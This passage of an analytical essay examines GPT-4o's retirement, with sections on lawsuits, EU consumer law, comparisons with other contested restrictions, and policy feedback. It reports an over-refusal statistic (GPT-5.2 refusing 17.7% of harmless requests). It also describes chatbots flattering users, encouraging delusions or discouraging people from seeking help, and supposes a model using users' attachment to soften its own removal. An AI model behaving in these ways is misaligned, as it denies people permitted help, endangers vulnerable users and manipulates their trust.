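More cases followed in October. Tech Justice Law (2026), one of the organizations behind the November suits, filed three, including a claim over a 15-year-old's death. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) count five private suits in one week, along with separate suits by the attorneys general of eight states. The states coordinated their filings, and many of their claims resemble those that states had recently settled with Meta.

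The plaintiffs have to show that ChatGPT contributed to the harm, which will often be the hardest part of the case, because someone who confided in a chatbot during a crisis might have come to harm without it. Chat records can show what the model replied, but not what the person would have done if it had replied differently. Their case would be stronger if the records showed that ChatGPT had repeatedly discouraged someone from seeking help they were considering.

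Courts also have to decide whether free speech law protects a chatbot's replies. In Garcia's case against Character.AI, a Florida judge rejected that defense in May 2025 and allowed the claim that the chatbot was a defective product to proceed. The parties later settled, so no higher court has reviewed the ruling. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* says the families are still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible.

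No public evidence shows that these suits led OpenAI to retire GPT-4o. California's rules of evidence may help explain why a company would avoid giving safety as its reason for retiring a model. Plaintiffs generally can't use a later repair to prove negligence, because allowing this might discourage repairs. But the state's Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that this protection does not cover strict liability, which can make a company responsible for a defective product even if it was careful. So plaintiffs could try to use GPT-4o's retirement as evidence of a defect, and a safety explanation would have strengthened their argument. If the cases proceed, OpenAI may have to hand over internal documents that reveal its reasons.

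### What consumer law could give GPT-4o's defenders

Three days before GPT-4o's retirement in February 2026, the #keep4o movement called on the FTC and the Senate Banking Committee to investigate OpenAI for deceiving consumers. Its members also threatened to cancel their subscriptions en masse, in Hirschman's terms using the threat of exit to strengthen voice.

The deception claim depends largely on whether OpenAI was already planning the retirement in October 2025, when Altman reportedly said it had no such plans. The campaign alleges this, but its timeline of public events doesn't prove it.

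Campaigners also prepared their accessibility survey for the justice departments of California and Delaware. OpenAI had not responded to it by May 2026, according to #Keep4o Community's *On the impact of removal, the failure of replacements* (2026). The campaign was by then asking for a paid add-on giving subscribers limited daily use of GPT-4o. This would answer the objection that other customers shouldn't have to pay for an old model, but it would not address any harm the model caused.

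In March, #keep4o campaigners published the *EU / EEA Consumer Complaint Guide* (2026), which covers 29 European countries. It tells subscribers to complain to OpenAI first, save the reply and allow two or three weeks. They can then go to their national European Consumer Centre, a free service that helps with cross-border disputes. The case would usually involve the Irish center because OpenAI's European contracts are with an Irish company. The process is voluntary, so the center can't order OpenAI to do anything.

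The guide relies on Directive 2019/770, an EU law on digital services. Under Article 19, a company that changes a continuing service must tell customers clearly. If the change harms their use of the service more than slightly, the company must give them reasonable advance notice, and they may end the contract free of charge. That right doesn't apply if the company lets them keep the unchanged version at no extra cost, so offering legacy access can satisfy the law.

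The directive's preamble says that the effect of a change should be judged objectively, by features such as quality and function. This is a problem for someone who misses Rui, because even if the loss is severe, a court might decide that the new model does everything a chatbot normally does. The guide cites more practical evidence from a test in which GPT-5.2 refused 17.7% of harmless requests, compared with 4.0% for GPT-4o. An automated system scored those refusals, and a court would probably want to know how the researchers chose the requests.

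Even a successful complaint might achieve little. A subscriber who paid €20 on February 1 for the month and ended the contract when GPT-4o disappeared on February 13 would have 15 of the 28 days left, so a proportional refund would be about €10.71. The guide's template asks OpenAI to restore the model or pay such a refund. Article 19 lets customers end the contract but does not entitle them to the old version. In Wu's sample, far more posts asked for GPT-4o than for compensation.

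No ruling or refund is publicly known to have resulted from the guide. The complaints could still be useful if enough people file them, because consumer agencies may investigate a pattern of complaints even if they would ignore a single one.

### Protection from harm and protection from sudden change

Officials who want harmful behavior removed quickly and officials who want customers to get fair notice can make opposite demands of a company. Suppose 400,000 people use a model every day, and each day it encourages a delusion in one out of every 10,000 of them. At 40 people a day, 90 days' notice would allow 3,600 more such conversations. Withdrawing the model immediately would prevent them, but nearly 400,000 other users would lose something they may depend on.

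European law gives companies some room to correct a model quickly. Article 19 applies to changes beyond those needed to keep a service up to the standard the law requires. A company could argue that correcting dangerous replies is part of meeting that standard. That argument would be harder to make if the company retired a model because few people used it.

Regulators could use that distinction to allow immediate safety fixes, with an explanation and a refund afterward, and require longer notice for commercial retirements. Companies would then be tempted to call every retirement a safety measure, although those facing lawsuits over a model would have the opposite incentive. Regulators would therefore need to see a company's test results instead of relying on its announcement. By OpenAI's own account, the retirement of GPT-4o would count as commercial, and 15 days' notice would probably be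 too short.

New York's companion law and California's two laws do not require companies to warn users before a companion changes or disappears. Under China's draft, companies should give notice when they take features offline. The draft set no minimum notice period, and Qwen and Doubao later gave their users very different amounts of time. Italy's 2023 order against Replika included no plan for adults attached to a character.

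## Which conditions decide whether a restriction survives?

A restriction seems most likely to survive when the people it affects supply only a small share of the revenue or votes the decision-maker needs. Sellers' support and a regulator's independence also matter, but each explanation has a clear exception among the cases below.

| Case | Attached group | Seller backing | Revenue or votes at stake | Substitutes | Notice | Who decided | Outcome |
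|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2025 | Unknown, but it was most users' default | None | Subscriptions, during a launch | GPT-5, which many found cold | None | OpenAI | Back for paying users in five days |
| GPT-4o, February 2026 | Perhaps 400,000 users a day | None | Subscriptions of a small minority | Warmer models and tone settings | 15 days | OpenAI | Retired on schedule |
| Replika, 2023 | Some of its 250,000 subscribers | None | Up to about $17.5 million a year | Rival apps | None | Luka, with an Italian regulator involved | Restored after seven weeks for old accounts only |
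| US flavored vapes, 2019–2026 | Many of 10 million adult vapers | Strong | Votes in close states, jobs and donations | Other vapes, cigarettes | Eight weeks in 2019 | Trump, then the FDA | Ban dropped in 2019, first fruit flavors authorized in 2026 |
| Loot boxes in Belgium, from 2018 | Unknown, with few complaints | Strong | Game companies' sales | VPNs and games that still sold them | Five months from inquiry to ruling | Gambling regulator | In force but poorly enforced |
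| British financial risk assessments, 2023–2026 | Some of the 3% of accounts affected | Strong from racing, mixed from bookmakers | A large share of bookmakers' income | Betting shops, racecourses, unlicensed sites | More than three years | Gambling Commission | Approved with concessions, not yet in use |

The sizes are not directly comparable, because nobody counted attached people in any of these disputes.

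### Sellers' money and users' numbers

Support from sellers can't explain the chatbot cases, because the seller made the change. GPT-4o fits this explanation worst, since its users got the model back in August 2025 without the seller's support. Where sellers did fight a restriction, results varied. American vape companies eventually got fruit flavors approved, and British racing got a delay. Belgium kept its ban on loot boxes but enforced it weakly.

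User numbers explain the outcomes a little better. The two GPT-4o decisions are the closest comparison because they involved the same product and company, and OpenAI held firm in 2026, when far fewer people were using the model. But user numbers alone don't explain why Replika's subscribers, at most 250,000 people, won back much of what they had lost, when the group that got nothing from OpenAI in 2026 was possibly larger.

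A restriction seems more likely to survive when the users who oppose it provide little of the decision-maker's support. This fits both the Replika and GPT-4o cases. Luka relied on subscription income from the one in eight Replika users who paid, whereas only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used GPT-4o. Vapers similarly worried a president who needed to win close states, but had little influence on a statewide referendum in California.

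Research on lobbying also gives reason to doubt that money decides most disputes. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) studied 98 issues in Washington and found that 60% of lobbying campaigns failed to change policy. Resources explained less than 5% of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts. *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later* (Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues) attributes this weak effect largely to the mix of rich and poor groups on each side. California had such a mix, with Michael Bloomberg's money on the side of parents and health groups.

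Baumgartner and colleagues also found a strong bias toward existing policy. That bias would have helped vapers in 2019, when flavors were already on sale, and British bettors, who opposed a measure that hadn't yet taken effect. It would have hurt GPT-4o's users in 2026, when nearly everyone had moved to a newer model. Replika fits this pattern poorly, since Luka reversed a restriction that had already been in place for seven weeks.

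Counting individual victories may understate business's advantage. A Good Authority article argues that companies can lose individual battles and still win overall, because they can afford to pursue many issues at once while citizen groups have to choose. American tobacco and vape companies lost the California vote and most of a Supreme Court case, then kept lobbying. *Big Tobacco comes out on top after FDA shake-up* (Abutaleb, Rumney and Prentice, 2026) reported in May that officials thought the FDA's looser rules could put hundreds more vapes and nicotine pouches on the market.

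The pattern may differ in Europe. Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall argue in *Interest Group Success in the European Union* that business is less successful overall than citizen groups in EU lawmaking, though it can protect its interests when there is little conflict between groups. Loot boxes may test this, because trade bodies and consumer groups openly disagree about the proposed Digital Fairness Act.

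In *Strength in Numbers*, Trumbull (2012) disputes the view, influenced by Olson, that consumers are too scattered to shape policy. Trumbull argues that the harder task is convincing legislators that a group's aims are legitimate, which consumers can do by allying with activists, regulators or part of an industry around a public benefit. Vapers had both a public-health argument and industry allies. Heavy spenders on loot boxes also had industry allies, but they lacked a public-benefit argument. GPT-4o's defenders made an argument about disability without a powerful ally to support it.

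### Regulators, elected leaders and companies

An unelected regulator should find it easier than an elected leader to keep a restriction in place. Trump gave way in 2019, while the Gambling Commission has kept most of its plan for financial risk assessments. Tupikova (2026), in *Gambling Commission Holds Its Line on Financial Risk Assessments*, reports that the Commission's acting chief executive was still answering critics in October. But the British government supported the checks, so the Commission has not had to defy a minister to keep them.

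The FDA is a harder test because the president changed while the law it applied stayed the same. The agency refused candy and fruit flavors under President Joe Biden (WTOP, 2026). It authorized its first fruit flavors under Trump, after the vaping industry had appealed to him for months, according to *FDA announces its first OK of fruit-flavored e-cigarettes for adults* (Perrone, 2026). The age lock on the approved device may also have contributed to the authorization. Still, a regulator's independence probably depends less on its legal status than on whether a politician can sideline the person who runs it.

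Belgium is the weakest example in the case for regulators. Its gambling regulator never backed down, but it enforced the ban so weakly that opponents had little reason to fight it. OpenAI is a different kind of exception. It answers to its customers far more directly than any regulator does, yet it held firm in 2026.

### Acting before people are attached

If attachment makes a change harder, as Naito argues, a developer should find the change easier if it acts early. OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic update of April 2025 within days and met no organized resistance, which is consistent with Naito's argument. But many users wanted that update gone, so the case is weak evidence of how users react to losing something they want to keep.

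GPT-4o fits the argument worst, because OpenAI failed to remove it in 2025 but succeeded six months later. In between, OpenAI kept most new users away from the model, much as Luka did by closing sexual role-play to new accounts. Delay therefore seems to make a correction harder while the old behavior is still spreading, but easier once new users stop taking it up.

Naito concludes that a backlash is more severe when attachment is high and the change is irreversible. But the severity of a backlash doesn't predict whether it succeeds. The February retirement was more final than the August removal, yet the protest against the retirement failed.

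Naito suggests estimating attachment from daily use, repeated returns after a retirement notice, and voluntary surveys about loss. A developer that recorded these measures before each retirement could study the question directly by comparing dozens of models, including those whose users barely noticed the change.

### How far six cases can go

These six disputes are well known because people fought over them. The comparison leaves out fixes that caused no trouble and fixes that a company abandoned before announcing them. It can reveal exceptions to a proposed rule, but it can't establish what caused any of the outcomes.

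A pattern can also appear by chance. Suppose each of the six cases had a yes-or-no outcome, and six possible explanations were no better than coin tosses at predicting it. There would be a 17% chance that at least one explanation got all six outcomes right or all six wrong, and a 77% chance that at least one got five or more right or five or more wrong. An explanation that fits all but one case therefore has only weak support, especially if someone thought of it after seeing the results.

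### The cost of keeping a fix

A simple model shows how one company could give way and later hold firm. The company keeps a fix if:

expected yearly cost of the old behavior > yearly revenue lost by removing it

The revenue lost is the number of attached subscribers multiplied by the share who would leave and the yearly price. The cost of keeping the old behavior is mainly legal. The company estimates it by multiplying the chance of losing a case by the likely payment, then adding the expense of running an old model.

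Suppose 800,000 attached subscribers pay $20 a month, and 10% of them would leave if the company corrected the model's behavior. The company would lose 80,000 subscribers paying $240 a year, or $19.2 million a year. Suppose also that keeping the old behavior risks one $50 million judgment each year. Ignoring running costs, the correction would save money on average if the chance of that judgment is above 38.4% a year, because 38.4% of $50 million is $19.2 million.

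| Hypothetical situation | Yearly revenue lost | Chance of a $50 million judgment above which the fix pays |
|---|---|---|
| 800,000 subscribers, 10% leave | $19.2 million | 38.4% |
| 800,000 subscribers, a better substitute, 2% leave | $3.84 million | 7.7% |
| 80,000 subscribers, 10% leave | $1.92 million | 3.8% |
| 8 million subscribers, 10% leave | $192 million | None, since the loss exceeds $50 million |

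Greater liability, like better substitutes, makes a fix more likely to pay for itself. If the possible judgment were $200 million, the fix in the first row would save money once the chance of that judgment passed 9.6%.

OpenAI's two decisions are consistent with this, since by February 2026 the attached group was smaller, the substitutes were better and the legal risk was greater. But OpenAI has not published how many people canceled or what it expected the lawsuits to cost, so outsiders can't check whether it reasoned this way.

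The formula probably overestimates the loss. If each subscriber costs $8 a month to serve, the company in the first row loses $11.5 million a year in profit, not $19.2 million. Some people would also return after a few months.

A company may also misjudge how many people will leave. One day after OpenAI removed GPT-4o, Altman promised to restore it, before most monthly subscriptions could have come up for renewal. In the illustration, waiting a month to see how many customers had really left would cost at most $1.6 million. That would be cheap, unless the company was in the middle of a launch and worried more about headlines.

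Reputation is one of the main things the model leaves out. Bad publicity about flattery or a reputation for breaking promises could drive away future customers. Employees may also refuse to keep working on an AI model they think is harmful. Giving way once can make the next group of users more willing to protest, an effect that won't appear in this year's accounts.

The most serious omission is harm that never leads to a lawsuit. If the woman with the café plan lost her $40,000 after a chatbot praised her idea, she would probably blame herself or the rent, so the company's calculation would not include her loss. The model may therefore predict what a company will do, but it can't be used to judge whether the company should do it.

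### How policies create their own defenders

The calculation treats the number of attached subscribers as fixed, but that number depends partly on a company's earlier decisions. Political scientists have studied the same process in government and call it policy feedback. E. E. Schattschneider wrote in 1935 that "new policies create a new politics."

Pensions for Union veterans of the American Civil War are a classic example of how a policy can become harder to reverse. As the pensions expanded, more veterans joined the Grand Army of the Republic, which then took a greater interest in pensions and set up a committee to lobby Congress. The political scientist Paul Pierson described another way this happens. People make commitments that depend on a policy, such as planning their retirement around a state pension, so reversing the policy becomes more disruptive.

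Some GPT-4o users in Lai's sample had made such commitments by building their work around the model. When OpenAI restored it, they had six more months to make others.

The dispute created new grievances, and some of the anger in 2026 was about how OpenAI had handled GPT-4o rather than what the model was like. In Wu's sample, about 8,800 posts dealt with OpenAI's response and whether users could trust the company, slightly more than the 8,500 about people's experiences with GPT-4o. Another 6,300 dealt with the campaign.

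But many policies don't create defenders. *Policy Feedback Effects on Mass Publics* (Larsen, 2019) reviewed 65 studies containing 578 estimates of how policies affected people's attitudes or political activity. Most of the estimates that Larsen could test were not statistically significant. The 94 estimates that Larsen could convert to a common scale averaged 0.13, meaning that a change of one standard deviation in a policy went with a change of 0.13 standard deviations in the outcome. As a simple correlation, that would explain less than 2% of the variation between people.

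The effects were larger for political participation than for general political attitudes, which matters here because a constituency needs people who act. But most of the studies compared people at a single point in time, so they could not track how a policy built up support. Larsen also included only published work, and researchers may be less likely to publish a study that finds no effect.

Jacobs and Mettler's *When and How New Policy Creates New Politics*, on the Affordable Care Act (the 2010 American health insurance law), argues that a new policy doesn't always change the politics around it, and that other forces may offset the change when it does. A policy's own effects can even reduce support for it. European farmers, fuel makers and environmental groups all backed subsidies for biofuels at first, but some turned against them as the effects on land use and food prices became clearer.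 A flattering chatbot could lose defenders in the same way if they saw enough of its bad advice fail.

This research is about governments and citizens. Customers can't vote out a company's managers, but they can leave a company much more easily than citizens can leave a country, so the effects may be quite different in size for a chatbot.

### Where the analogy fails

Nicotine causes physical dependence, and people who stop using it can have withdrawal symptoms. There is no comparable evidence of physical dependence on chatbots. Losing a chatbot may not always be easier, though, because nobody sells a replacement for a particular companion, whereas a vaper who can't buy mango-flavored vapes can still get nicotine from a tobacco-flavored one. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes people trying to make their own replacements.

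Chatbot users also have no voting bloc comparable to the vapers'. If all 400,000 of GPT-4o's remaining daily users had been American adults spread evenly across the country, about 12,000 would have lived in Michigan, compared with some 300,000 vapers. If 2% of those 12,000 had switched parties over the issue, 240 people would have switched, far too few to worry a president. A politician might pay more attention if a law changed the chatbot that most voters use.

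A developer can alter a model without anyone outside knowing. A regulator can buy a vape, test the liquid and expect others from the same batch to match, but has no such assurance with a chatbot. A developer could therefore introduce a fix without provoking a protest and later remove it without announcing the change, and a comparison of public disputes would miss both events.

A model can also discuss its own removal with the people who use it. Vape shops campaigned for their products too, but they didn't talk to each customer in private for hours. The developer could use the same conversations to have the model explain the change in a voice each user trusts, which might soften the loss. But that would also use people's attachment to win their consent, and they might not realize the company had written the message.
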